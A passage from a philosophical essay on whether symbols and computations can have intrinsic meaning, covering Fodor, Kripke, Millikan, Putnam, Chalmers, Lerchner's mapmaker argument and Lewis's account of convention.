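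Müller takes a different lesson from Wittgenstein. He says computers only act according to rules and don't follow them, because following a rule requires understanding it. A processor carrying out a program is no different in principle from a drinks machine that takes a coin and delivers a can. But Müller also treats understanding a rule as interpreting it, a view Wittgenstein rejected. The walker doesn't interpret the signpost, yet she isn't much like a drinks machine, since she can notice that she has taken the wrong path.

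Fodor needed an answer of this kind because his own theory was open to the regress. If understanding English requires translating it into Mentalese, understanding Mentalese might require a third language. Tanney (2009) sets out Fodor's reply in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*. A computer translates instructions from a programming language into machine code, but it doesn't have to translate the machine code into anything, because engineers have built the circuits so that each piece of code is a physical state that causes the right next state. Fodor thought that Mentalese is like the machine code, and that brains are built to run on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes this as the standard response, on which people think *in* Mentalese but don't perceive it, reflect on it or interpret it.

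Critics then ask why the explanation couldn't stop one step earlier. If a language can work without translation, perhaps English does, and Mentalese is superfluous. Fodor answered that people have to learn English, whereas Mentalese is innate. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, point out that this answers a question about learning, but the critics asked about understanding. Their better answer is that philosophers have other reasons to believe in an inner language, such as people's ability to reason about imaginary situations and to think an apparently unlimited number of new thoughts. These reasons would justify including Mentalese in a theory even if it got its meaning in exactly the same way as English.

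That reply answers the charge that the hypothesis is pointless, but it doesn't explain how a Mentalese word comes to mean anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even the best developed proposals to explain this have serious problems that nobody knows how to solve, and that attempts became less frequent in the 2000s.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that a computer's data structures are, in effect, "representations that understand themselves". In his example, a command to dig reaches the shovel through a lot of switching machinery, and we can think of parts of the machinery as contractors and subcontractors, each with a simpler job than the one above it. Similarly, in a machine that sorts letters by postcode, one part finds the digits, another distinguishes a 3 from an 8, and each of these has smaller parts that detect whether a spot on the paper is dark. A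 photocell can do that last job without understanding anything. If every division leaves simpler jobs, the series of interpreters comes to an end.

I would be wrong to treat this as proof that the machine understands postcodes.

 

The division ends only a series of abilities, so somebody who agrees with Searle can accept every step of it and still say that nothing in the machine knows what a postcode is. Dennett thought that refusing to call such states representations would be little more than fussiness about words. Tanney replies that the dispute is about more than words, because Fodor claimed that representations really exist in the head and cause behaviour.

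The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon avoided talk of understanding altogether. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, used two definitions:

- An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.
- A system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system, given the expression, can carry out the process.

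They added that what a symbol may designate is not fixed in advance, so their symbols are arbitrary in the usual sense. The awning pair lacks much of what they required of a full symbol system, such as the means to create and modify expressions, but we can still apply the definitions to it. Machine 2 interprets A because it carries out the process of opening the awning when it receives A. A also designates the awning, because Machine 2 can move it, and the weather, because the movement depends on it. By the same reasoning, A designates the sensor on the roof. The definitions don't require an interpreter with a mind, but they allow a single symbol to stand for many things.

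### Correct use and mistaken use

A more serious difficulty is that the definitions don't count a miswired machine's response as a mistake. Suppose the engineer miswires Machine 2 so that it folds the awning when it receives A. Its behaviour still depends on the weather, so A still designates the weather, and Machine 2 now interprets A by folding the awning.

Saul Kripke raised the general problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose Ann has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke invented an operation, "quus", that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Everything Ann has done so far fits both operations. She now works out 68 plus 57 and says 125. The problem is to explain what makes it true that she meant addition by "plus" all along, so that 5 would have been wrong.

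Kripke argued that Ann's dispositions do not determine what she means by "plus", even if she was always disposed to say 125. Suppose instead that she tends to forget to carry, and is disposed to say 115. If her dispositions determine what she means, then "plus" means an operation that gives 115, and she has made no mistake. We could count only her dispositions when she is careful and alert, but then we need to know which conditions those are. If we pick the ones in which she gives the right answers, we have already assumed what she means. Kripke also thought that dispositions can't be meanings because they concern what Ann *will* say and not what she *should* say.

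He extended the point to machines. A calculator with a loose wire gives wrong answers judged by what its designer wanted, but as a physical object it only does what its wiring makes it do. This is a problem for Fodor, who said that an event in the nervous system can count as a command to a muscle if it is enough to activate the muscle, "barring mechanical breakdown". Fodor needs some way to tell a breakdown from normal working, and physics alone doesn't provide one. Dennett's simplest parts have the same problem, since a photocell that registers a dark spot as light follows the laws of physics too.

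Tanney makes a similar objection with a story about baking. As a child she put a cup of milk into some oatmeal biscuits when the recipe asked for a tablespoon. Chemistry can explain why the mixture was runny, but the recipe is needed to show that she made a mistake. She thinks that philosophers who build the rules into the machinery can no longer use them to identify mistakes. She also doubts that we should look for meaning inside the head at all. She compares this to testing a penny in a laboratory to find the source of its purchasing power, which depends on banks and shops.

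Wittgenstein's walker is in a better position, because other people can tell her that she has gone the wrong way. But this makes correctness depend on a community. It doesn't help with two machines on a roof, and a sceptic can still ask what makes the community's shared habits correct, just as they can ask about Ann's.

### Millikan's answer from biological function

The philosopher Ruth Millikan looked for a standard of correctness in natural selection. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts, by pumping, helped animals survive and produce offspring with hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. So a thing's function can differ from what it is disposed to do, and nobody has to assign that function.

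Signals can have functions too. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when danger was nearby, so on Millikan's account the slap means danger. It would mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms. A beaver that slaps in response to a falling branch has made a mistake, whether or not any beaver or zoologist interprets the slap.

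Millikan answered Kripke with the example of hoverflies. A male catches a female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. We can invent a rival rule by adding a clause that changes the angle only for some speed his ancestors never encountered. Millikan replies that the added clause plays no part in explaining how those ancestors caught their mates, and that the hoverfly's purpose is to conform to the rule that does explain it. This assumes that there is a fact about which explanation is right, but that fact doesn't depend on anybody reading the hoverfly's states.

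No one's ancestors survived by adding 68 and 57, so Millikan's theory has to allow for new functions. She holds that a general learning mechanism can pass on its own function to the particular thoughts it produces. This is harder to test than the part of her theory about hearts. There is also a dispute over how precisely selection can determine meaning. A frog's tongue catches flies, but flies are also food and small dark moving things, and the frog's ancestors would have done equally well whichever of these descriptions applied.

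A stranger difficulty comes from Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact duplicate of a living man. The duplicate talks just as the man does, but it has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's account its states have no functions and mean nothing. Millikan accepted this conclusion, but people who agreed with Horst that demons make no difference to what we believe may find it hard to accept, since the missing history makes no difference to how the duplicate behaves either.

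The awning pair is a clearer case. The engineer gave Machine 2 its function, so folding in the rain is a mistake because of her purposes, and the letter's meaning is derived. If a factory copied only the designs whose awnings work, the pair would have a history of selection, but that selection would depend on the customers' wishes, whereas the selection of beavers doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

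### Müller's dilemma

Müller's 2009 dilemma states most clearly what a computer seems to lack. Its first half is that computing with meaningful symbols presupposes meaning. If thinking is this kind of computing, children can't get their first symbols by thinking, so those symbols must be innate. Müller notes that Fodor accepted this conclusion, but that many people want his theory without it.

Critics find it hard to believe that anyone is born with a symbol for carburettors. Fodor's view was slightly less strange, because by "innate" he meant unlearned. He agreed that people acquire the concept only through experience, but he denied that they learn it by testing hypotheses, because a child can't test the hypothesis that a word means carburettors unless the child can already think about carburettors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of acquisition with catching a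 cold.

The first half of the dilemma shows only that meaning must come before the individual's own thinking. The dependence would be circular if only that thinking could supply the meaning. If Millikan is right, natural selection could have supplied some of it long before the individual was born, so the individual's thinking would depend on earlier selection.

The other half begins with meaningless symbols. The philosopher John Haugeland argued that no computer can begin this way, because a processor has to respond to its instructions as meaningful. Müller disagrees. He distinguishes three descriptions of a computer: one of its physical switches, one of those switches as 0s and 1s, and one of what the 0s and 1s represent. The same circuit can perform a logical operation or add two digits without carrying, depending on how we describe it, but it runs the same way even if nobody describes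 it.

But if such a machine is possible, Müller thinks it could never acquire meaning. He says Searle was too generous to the computer in his Chinese room argument. The man in the room knows that Chinese is a language and that some of its characters refer to things, and he may want to learn it. A real computer starts without this knowledge or desire, so even if it *could* acquire meaning, it wouldn't. Müller suggests that desire is what distinguishes people and animals from computers, and that it is not a matter of computation.

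This half of the argument is weaker. It assumes that desires, attention and intentions must come before any meaning, which Millikan denies. It is also hard to end the explanation with desire, because a desire to refer to gold is already about gold. We would need to ask how it came to be about gold, and the argument from Reid and Husserl would apply again. A simpler drive, such as hunger, may not need to be about anything in that way, but then Müller would have to show why no machine could have such a drive.

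Müller later moved closer to his opponents' position. In 2015 he argued that nobody can meet Taddeo and Floridi's demand for an account that starts with no semantic resources, and that their own solution doesn't meet it. He concluded that the only sensible problem is how to explain and reproduce the "behavioural ability and function of meaning" in artificial agents.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

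The positions are easier to compare if we write down the claims that produce the regress.

1. Some thoughts have meaning.
2. Thoughts get their meaning from symbols inside the thinker.
3. A symbol has meaning only if somebody's meaningful thoughts give it one.
4. Borrowing meaning in a circle, or without end, doesn't produce any.

Horst keeps the claim that symbols depend on thoughts, so he has to deny that thoughts get their meaning from symbols. This leaves him with no explanation of how thoughts come to be about things, but he says psychologists can manage without one. In 2009, Müller also denied that thoughts get their meaning from symbols, unless the symbols have built-in meaning, but he appealed to desire to explain how thoughts come to be about things.

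Fodor, Dennett and Millikan deny that a symbol needs somebody's thoughts to give it meaning. So does Harnad, who thinks a system's senses can give its symbols meaning. They avoid the regress, but they have to explain what determines a symbol's meaning and what makes a use of it mistaken. Millikan has the most complete account of mistakes, but it applies only to things with the right kind of history.

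In *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Schweizer thinks the problem has lasted so long because its assumptions are incompatible. He would give up the traditional view that having states about things is the criterion of a mind. That comes close to denying that thoughts have meaning in the sense Harnad wanted to explain, and Schweizer still has to account for why a thought about horses seems so plainly to be about horses.

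The claim that symbols depend on thoughts has the least support of the four. It is true of notes left by dying lawyers, and Horst made a good case that it is true of ordinary writing. But he allowed that inner symbols might have another kind of meaning, and his first objection to this idea was that nobody had said clearly what that kind was.

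## Relabelling arguments: how far behaviour fixes an interpretation

One candidate for the kind of meaning Horst asked about is simple. Perhaps a symbol means whatever it must mean for the system's behaviour to make sense. This works only if the behaviour rules out almost every interpretation that somebody could invent. Philosophers test this by relabelling the system's symbols and seeing which assignments of meaning still fit. (An interpretation is again an assignment of meanings here.)

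### One gate, eight functions

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic device with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise.

To work out what the device computes, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1. If high is 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If high is 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the unchanged device computes OR.

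We could also choose the labels separately for each wire. With two choices for each of the three wires, there are eight labellings, and each gives a different function.

| How we read the inputs | If a high output is 1 | If a high output is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| High is 1 on both | 1 only for 1, 1 (AND) | 0 only for 1, 1 |
| High is 1 on the first, 0 on the second | 1 only for 1, 0 | 0 only for 1, 0 |
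| High is 0 on the first, 1 on the second | 1 only for 0, 1 | 0 only for 0, 1 |
| High is 0 on both | 1 only for 0, 0 | 0 only for 0, 0 (OR) |

However we label the wires, one combination of input voltages gives a different output from the other three. This excludes half of the 16 possible functions from two such inputs to one output. For example, the device can't compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, because that function gives 1 for two combinations and 0 for the other two.

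If we use one convention for all three wires, only AND and OR remain. But we don't have to, because the gate works the same however inconsistently we label it. The awning, by contrast, stops working if the engineer rewires only one of its machines. Engineers also mix conventions on purpose, as in the many chips with a reset pin that counts as "on" when its voltage is low.

If we join several copies of the gate and want them all to count as computing the same function, we have a reason to use one convention for both inputs and the output. When one copy's output feeds another's first input, the two share a wire, so they must have the same convention. If an output also feeds a second input somewhere, that input must have the same convention too. The only remaining interpretations are AND and OR.

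A circuit with a thousand wires has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings if we label each wire separately, but only two if we use the same convention for all of them. Nothing inside the circuit determines which of the two to use, because we can always exchange 0 and 1 everywhere. Logicians call the function that results from this exchange the dual of the original.

A few functions are their own duals. A device that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 does so on either reading, and a device that takes a majority vote among three inputs still does so when 0 and 1 are exchanged. Such functions make up a smaller share of the total as the number of inputs grows. Of the 2^(2^*n*) functions with *n* inputs, 2^(2^(*n*−1)) are their own duals. That is 4 out of 16 for two inputs, but only one in 65,536 for five. So we can't expect greater complexity to remove the last ambiguity.

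### Grouping the states

Before we can label voltages, we have to decide which to count as the same. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir illustrate this in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* with a device that has three voltage ranges: 0 to 3 volts, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10. Its output is in the top range if exactly one input is in the top range, in the bottom range if both inputs are in the bottom range, and in the middle range otherwise.

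The device computes exclusive OR if we count only the top range as 1, and OR if we count both the middle and top ranges as 1. These functions aren't duals, so exchanging 0 and 1 can't turn one into the other. We can therefore choose how to group the ranges into states, as well as how to name those states.

A neighbouring device could make one grouping more relevant than the other. A lamp that lights only at 7 volts or more would respond to the exclusive OR, and a lamp that lights at 4 volts or more would respond to the OR. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that such surroundings determine what a system computes. Some choose the finest grouping, which keeps all three ranges separate, while others think the answer depends on what the states represent or on what scientists want to explain.

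Relabelling can also change which arithmetic operation we take a machine to perform. Horst's adding machine still added when he doubled every number. But suppose we instead read each number *x* in an adding machine as 2 to the power of *x*. When the machine adds 2 and 3 to get 5, we read it as multiplying 4 by 8 to get 32. Slide rules work this way, since the user adds lengths and reads off a product.

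Fresco and colleagues raise the same question about a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. We can describe the neuron as adding its inputs or, if we treat the inputs as logarithms, as multiplying the numbers they represent. They conclude that neuroscientists can't tell which it does from its inputs and outputs, and have to look at the structures around it. This is useful advice for finding out what the neuron is for, but the need for it shows that the neuron's own behaviour doesn't fix an interpretation.

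### Putnam's permutation

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly in the early 1980s that we could know which sentences of a whole language are true and still not know what its words refer to.

Suppose a language describes a world that contains only a cat, a dog and a parrot. The cat and the dog are furry. The dog chases the cat, and the cat chases the parrot. We now move every reference to the cat onto the dog, every reference to the dog onto the parrot, and every reference to the parrot onto the cat.

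| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the parrot |
| "Polly" | the parrot | the cat |
| "is furry" | true of the cat and the dog | true of the dog and the parrot |
| "chases" | holds from dog to cat and from cat to parrot | holds from parrot to dog and from dog to cat |

"Tibbles is furry" is true on the ordinary interpretation because the cat is furry. It is also true on the permuted interpretation, where "Tibbles" refers to the dog and "is furry" is true of the dog. "Polly is furry" is false on both. "Rex chases Tibbles" is true on both, although on the permuted interpretation it is about the parrot and the dog. On that interpretation "is furry" doesn't mean being furry and "chases" doesn't mean chasing, so both can apply to the parrot even though it has no fur and doesn't chase dogs.

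The method works for every sentence of the language. Let *I* be the ordinary interpretation and *π* the permutation, which moves each object to another. "Tibbles is furry" is true on the ordinary interpretation if *I*(Tibbles) is in *I*(furry). It is true on the permuted interpretation if *π*(*I*(Tibbles)) is one of the objects to which *π* moves the members of *I*(furry). These conditions are equivalent because *π* never moves two objects to the same object. Sentences with "not", "and", "all" and "some" also keep their truth values, since the same three animals exist on either interpretation. Three objects have 3! = 6 permutations, counting the one that moves nothing, so six interpretations assign the same truth value to any given sentence.

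Watching people speak does not settle what their words refer to. Suppose Ann says "Tibbles is here" when the cat comes in. We can interpret "Tibbles" as referring to the dog if we also reinterpret "is here" so that it is true of the dog exactly when the cat is here. Ann's sentence is then true in the same circumstances as before. Putnam did this for all possible circumstances, with an interpretation of "A cat is on a mat" on which "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world.

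The obvious reply is that cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam answered that "cause" is one more word, which we can permute along with the others. David Lewis and Michael Devitt thought he had missed the point. A causal theorist claims that causation itself determines reference, whatever anyone calls it. She isn't adding a sentence about causes to the language and asking for an interpretation that makes it true. Lewis and Devitt seem right. The permutation shows that the truth values of sentences don't determine reference, but something else might. A causal theory must still explain which of its many causes a word refers to, as Müller's example of gold showed.

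### Does a rock run every program?

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam made the more extreme claim that almost any object has almost any computational organisation, if we may group its states as we like. He had earlier introduced functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on how a system's states are organised and not on what the system is made of.

We can interpret a rock as running a program that alternates between two states, X and Y. The rock warms, cools and loses grains, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Over four successive seconds, it passes through the states *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄. If we count *r*₁ and *r*₃ as X, and *r*₂ and *r*₄ as Y, the rock goes through X, Y, X, Y, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. A longer list of labels would match the rock to a longer run of a more complicated program. Searle claimed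 in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of movements among its molecules had the right structure.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that if running the right program were enough for consciousness, and every object ran every program, rocks and clouds would be conscious. They take this as a reason to reject the idea that the right program is enough.

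The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a program is more than a sequence of states. It also specifies what would have happened if things had gone differently. Suppose a program moves from X to Y if somebody presses a button and otherwise stays in X. Nobody pressed a button on the rock, and the list of labels covers only the states the rock went through. We have no reason to think that a press would have sent the rock into a state we had labelled Y.

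Chalmers found that this requirement isn't enough by itself. Suppose we attach a clock and a dial to the rock. For a simple program without inputs, we could label the combinations of clock times and dial settings so that every "what if" came out right. He therefore also required that a program's states have parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each cell must correspond to its own part of the object, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies. An arbitrary list of labels is very unlikely to achieve this for a rock.

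Chalmers's reply defeats the claim about rocks and the version of Bishop and Nasuto's argument that depends on it. It doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. The gate would respond correctly to all four input combinations on either reading, so both readings pass his test. Papayannopoulos and colleagues note that he accepts some such indeterminacy and doesn't find it alarming.

### Prediction as a test

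The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed testing interpretations by how well they predict. Suppose Ben thinks that one of Ann's internal symbols stands for the number of people in a room. For Ben, the interpretation is perfect if his expectations about the symbol always match his expectations about the number of people. For example, if he thinks there is a 70% chance that three people are in the room, he should give the same chance to Ann's symbol having the value three.

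Armstrong thinks this is too demanding in practice. Ben should trust Ann's symbol more when she is in the room and he isn't, and less if the light is poor and somebody has brought in a lifelike robot. So Ben should ask what the symbol stands for and in which circumstances, and expect a messy answer.

The relations between symbols are also evidence of what the symbols mean. If a stranger's word could mean either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and he nearly always expects fur when he uses it, "rabbit" is the better guess.

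Armstrong also compares two long books in a lost script, one an encyclopaedia and the other a random string of characters. A short bilingual text would be enough to decipher the encyclopaedia. Someone could also devise a key that turned the random book into an encyclopaedia, but the key would have to contain nearly all the knowledge. This is another reason to dismiss Searle's wall, since a key that matches the wall's molecules to a run of WordStar has to include the whole run, and we learn nothing about word processing from the wall. The argument is weaker against Putnam's permutation, because its key needs only a line or two about which animal replaces which.

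A successful prediction also doesn't show what Ann's symbols mean to *her*. Armstrong imagines that Ann feels fear and disgust together only when she is cold. Ben could treat that combination as a symbol for cold and use it to predict the temperature, even though Ann has no such symbol. The test shows that her states carry information Ben can use, but Harnad wanted to know what would give them meaning if Ben weren't there.

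### Lerchner's mapmaker

If an outsider has to choose a system's states and their labels, computation may exist only for outsiders. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind builds on this idea to argue that running a program could never make a machine conscious. He is arguing against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation would produce experience in any material.

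On the usual account, a machine carries out a computation if we can map its physical states to abstract states so that the physical changes match the steps of the computation. Lerchner asks where the mapping and the abstract states come from. The machine supplies only voltages, and he thinks even a stable voltage is not yet a symbol. Somebody has to treat a whole range of voltages as one item in a fixed alphabet, a step he calls "alphabetization". A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because both values count as the same symbol.

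Lerchner calls whoever makes this division a mapmaker. A mapmaker needs concepts, and Lerchner thinks concepts come from finding what many experiences have in common. His main example is a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key we use to decode it, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices.

1. A physical process is a computation only if a mapmaker has divided its states into symbols.
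2. A mapmaker must have concepts, and having concepts requires experience.
3. So computation depends on experience.
4. Anyone who explains experience by computation is therefore explaining the mapmaker by something that already requires one.

This is close to Horst's argument about symbols and minds, with experience in place of thought. But Lerchner allows that sensors and motors can connect a robot's symbols with things in the world. He thinks this solves the part of the grounding problem that concerns reference, and denies only that it gives the robot experience. So even if his argument succeeds, a robot's symbols could still refer to things.

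The example of 2.0 and 2.1 volts is weaker than it looks. If the next transistor responds to both voltages in the same way, the circuit groups them together whether or not anybody decides it should. Lerchner could say that this is only physical stability and that the mapmaker makes the group a symbol, but then the mapmaker seems to add only a name.

Lerchner also has to explain why a mapmaker's own brain doesn't need another mapmaker. He answers that nobody inside the brain reads its states, and that the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters its continuous surroundings into distinct states. But if metabolism, a physical process, can do this without an earlier mapmaker, we need a reason why a circuit couldn't.

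### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

*Beyond the Abstraction Fallacy* agrees with Lerchner that computation can't produce consciousness but warns that his argument may beg the question. A functionalist, it notes, could object that he assumes that consciousness comes before computation in order to prove that it can't come after. The objection is strongest against his second premise. A program that sorts images by similarity can find what red things have in common, but Lerchner denies that it has a concept of red, because it has never experienced red. Functionalists would reject this, so he can't rely on it in an argument against them.

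Lerchner's first premise could mean that describing a process as computation requires a mapmaker, or that the process isn't computation without one. Classifying a process as digestion requires concepts, but stomachs digested food before anyone had the concept of digestion. A piece of paper, however, isn't money unless people treat it as money. If computing is like digestion, only describing it requires a mapmaker and there is no circle, so Lerchner's objection requires computing to be like money.

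Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, argue that computation is more like digestion, in that it happens whatever an observer calls it. They agree with Lerchner that labels depend on an observer, and that a single series of voltages can have many incompatible readings. But a computer is also organised so that different inputs would have produced different series. Chalmers makes this point, and it applies to the device that could be interpreted as playing a melody. Engineers choose to call a voltage in a transistor "1", but the transistor's switching doesn't depend on that name.

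Ma and Kanai separate three kinds of choice. The choice of labels is arbitrary. A scientist can be wrong about which variables to study and where to draw the system's boundaries, because the effects she predicts may fail to appear when she intervenes. The third choice is how finely to divide the states, which they think the system's own dynamics can settle, for example by showing at which level we learn most from an intervention about what happens next. In their view, any computational property that matters for consciousness must stay the same under relabelling, as a triangle's angles do when we swap the axes of a graph.

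One combination of input voltages to the gate gives a different output from the other three under all eight labellings. But "computes AND" stops being true if 0 and 1 are exchanged, so it can't be the kind of property that Ma and Kanai have in mind. A structure that stays the same under every relabelling also doesn't determine what any of its parts stands for. Ma and Kanai's reply defends computation against Lerchner's argument, but grounding symbols requires more than that. They leave open whether relations to the environment, which Harnad appealed to, also matter.

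Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner. They accept that a good computational description has to match the causes at work in a mechanism, and that larger systems allow fewer consistent descriptions. But they think several always remain, and that somebody has to choose the states, the boundaries and the mapping. Natural selection can't settle the choice, because it favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, and the same mechanism would help just as much whether we described it as computing AND or OR.

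This shows that we can't describe a computation without making choices. It doesn't show that those choices create the computation, just as choosing between metres and feet doesn't create a mountain's height. Bishop and Nasuto reply to proposals of this sort that a well-drawn map is still a map. That is true, but Ma and Kanai's claim is about the causal organisation that the map describes.

Bishop and Nasuto reply to the charge of begging the question by saying that the functionalists are the ones who argue in a circle. If a functionalist counts a machine as conscious because it runs the right program, she can't use that machine as evidence that the right program produces consciousness. This is a fair warning, but a mistake by functionalists wouldn't repair Lerchner's argument.

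Their more substantial answer is that consciousness depends on metabolism, the process by which an organism continually produces and maintains itself. Biologists can study metabolism without assuming anything about experience, so this would give Lerchner an independent reason to distinguish organisms from circuits. In support, Bishop and Nasuto cite an experiment in which Nasuto and others connected a culture of living rat neurons to a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but the system showed no sign of understanding or of acting for itself. Functionalists would probably have predicted the same result, since a small culture lacks most of the organisation of a rat's brain. If consciousness does depend on metabolism, the argument for that has to come from biology, and the fact that a circuit can be relabelled adds little to it.

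### Contradiction, indeterminacy or notation

Bishop and Nasuto describe the gate's two readings as incompatible, but both can be true because "1" stands for a high voltage in one reading and a low voltage in the other. For the inputs 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, which would be a contradiction only if "1" meant the same voltage in both readings. In the same way, a room can be at both 20 degrees and 68 degrees if one figure is in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit.

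The readings can even amount to the same claim about the world. Suppose a car has two seat belts, each with a sensor that sends a high voltage when the belt is fastened, and the car will start only if the gate's output is high. If high is 1, we can take 1 to mean "fastened" on the inputs and "will start" on the output. The gate then computes AND, and the car will start only if both belts are fastened. If low is 1, we can take 1 to mean "unfastened" on the inputs and "won't start" on the output. The gate then computes OR, and the car won't start if either belt is unfastened.

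Not every relabelling is harmless in this way. If we read low as 1 but still took 1 to mean "fastened", we would be wrong about the belts. The connection between the belts and the voltages rules out low meaning "fastened", whichever numeral we assign to low.

The philosopher Frances Egan draws a similar line between what we choose and what we discover. According to her *How to Think about Mental Content*, a device adds if we can map its physical states to numbers so that its states for two numbers cause its state for their sum. She remarks that such mappings are easy to find, so most philosophers want more than a mapping before they say that a state represents something. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she argues that the mapping still describes something real, which is how the device's states cause one another. The claim that the states represent numbers follows trivially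 from the mapping and adds little. She compares this with a printed map, where some colours show the height of the land and others only make the map easier to read.

The device with three voltage ranges is a better candidate for real indeterminacy. If nothing is attached to its output, no fact makes OR rather than exclusive OR *the* function it computes. This is a problem only if there must be a single answer, since the device does respond in both ways. Fresco and colleagues speculate that brains exploit this indeterminacy, so that one group of neurons serves several tasks because different neighbours use different computations.

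So far there is no circle either, since an engineer can record every voltage before she assigns a meaning to any of them.

Putnam's permutation is harder to dismiss as a difference in notation, because we state both of his interpretations in our own language, where "cat" and "dog" refer to different animals. If Ann is thinking about one particular animal when she says "Tibbles", at most one of the interpretations is right. Either something besides the truth of her sentences determines which animal she means, or there is no fact about which one she means.

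Causes help narrow the interpretation in Ann's case, as they do with the seat belts, but they leave the kind of ambiguity that let the awning's A mean either rain or a wet sensor. When a driver pushes a spare buckle into the socket instead of fastening the belt, the signal is false if it means that the belt is fastened, but true if it means that a buckle is in the socket.

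## Game theory: how a convention can begin without an agreement

The engineers who designed the seat-belt circuit could discuss which voltage should stand for a fastened belt. People without a language could not have discussed which sound should stand for a horse. If words have their meanings by convention, if every convention is an agreement, and if people need words to agree, then no convention could have given the first words their meanings. This is the agreement problem, and it is the circularity objection applied to a whole community. (An interpretation is still an assignment of meanings here.)

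### Russell's elders and Quine's regress

Bertrand Russell wrote in 1921 that we can hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow and a wolf a wolf. The philosopher W. V. Quine later asked, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" He had already found a similar difficulty in the view that the truths of logic hold by convention.

Quine (1936), in *Truth by Convention*, pointed out that there are infinitely many logical truths, so nobody could adopt them one at a time. Suppose we instead adopt a general convention that every sentence of the form "If *p*, then *p*" is true. To conclude that "If snow is white, then snow is white" is true, we have to reason that every sentence of that form is true and that this sentence has that form. This inference already uses logic, so if logic comes only from conventions, we need a second convention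 to permit it, more logic to apply the second convention, and so on. The regress is vicious because we can't apply any convention until we have applied another. The first convention also contains the word "every", and nobody could understand it if such words had no meaning until the conventions were in place.

As a way out, Quine considered that people might adopt a convention by behaving in a certain way and put it into words later, just as they speak before anyone writes a grammar. He admitted that this fits what people do. But he couldn't see how adopting an unspoken convention differed from simply behaving that way, and he feared that "convention" would become "an idle label". Everyone in a village sleeps, for example, but sleeping isn't a convention.

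### How expectations can replace an agreement

David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), tried to explain how an unspoken convention could start and what makes it more than a habit. He began with coordination problems, an idea he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. In these, people gain by matching their choices, and more than one match would do. In Oberlin, Ohio, Lewis's hometown, local telephone calls used to end without warning after three minutes. To go on talking, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back, though a rule that the older person should ring back would have worked almost as well.

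A combination of choices is an equilibrium if nobody could have done better by changing only their own choice. For a convention, Lewis also required that nobody would have done better if just one other person had chosen differently. He imagined partygoers who like to dress as the majority does but also want a few badly dressed guests to sneer at. If everybody dresses alike, nobody would have done better by changing their own clothes, so this is an equilibrium. It isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because the guests wish that somebody else had dressed differently.

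A coordination problem has more than one good solution, so nobody can find the right choice just by working out what is best. Ann should ring back if she expects Ben to wait, and Ben should wait if he expects Ann to ring. Ann can try to imagine Ben's reasoning, but it includes his attempt to imagine hers, and they can't work out who should ring from this alone, however long they continue. They need some expectation to start from. Lewis's main insight was that an agreement solves the problem by creating expectations, and that other things can create them too.

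A convention may begin because one choice stands out, which Lewis called salience. Schelling asked people when and where they would go to meet a friend in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Past success can also make a choice stand out. If Ann happened to ring back yesterday while Ben waited, each may expect the other to do the same today, even if yesterday's success was luck. Every further success strengthens the expectation. Lewis compared the result to the song "we're here because we're here because we're here", but the circle runs through time, as it does with the heater and the room's temperature. Yesterday's calls lead to today's expectations, which lead to today's calls.

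But a precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose Ann rang Ben yesterday and also rang him back. Today Ben rang Ann, and the call has just ended. Doing "the same" as yesterday could mean that Ann rings back, or that the original caller, now Ben, does. More examples would help, but countless rules fit any finite number of them, just as both addition and "quus" fitted Ann's past sums. Lewis replied that people mostly notice the same similarities and ignore the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports the economist Robert Sugden's objection that matching one another's sense of similarity is a further coordination problem. So Lewis has to assume that people are already alike in this respect. But they could be alike because they have similar brains, even if they have never talked.

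### What makes a regularity a convention

Lewis's full definition concerns a situation that keeps recurring in some population. A regularity in how people behave in that situation is a convention if the following are true and are common knowledge among them:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
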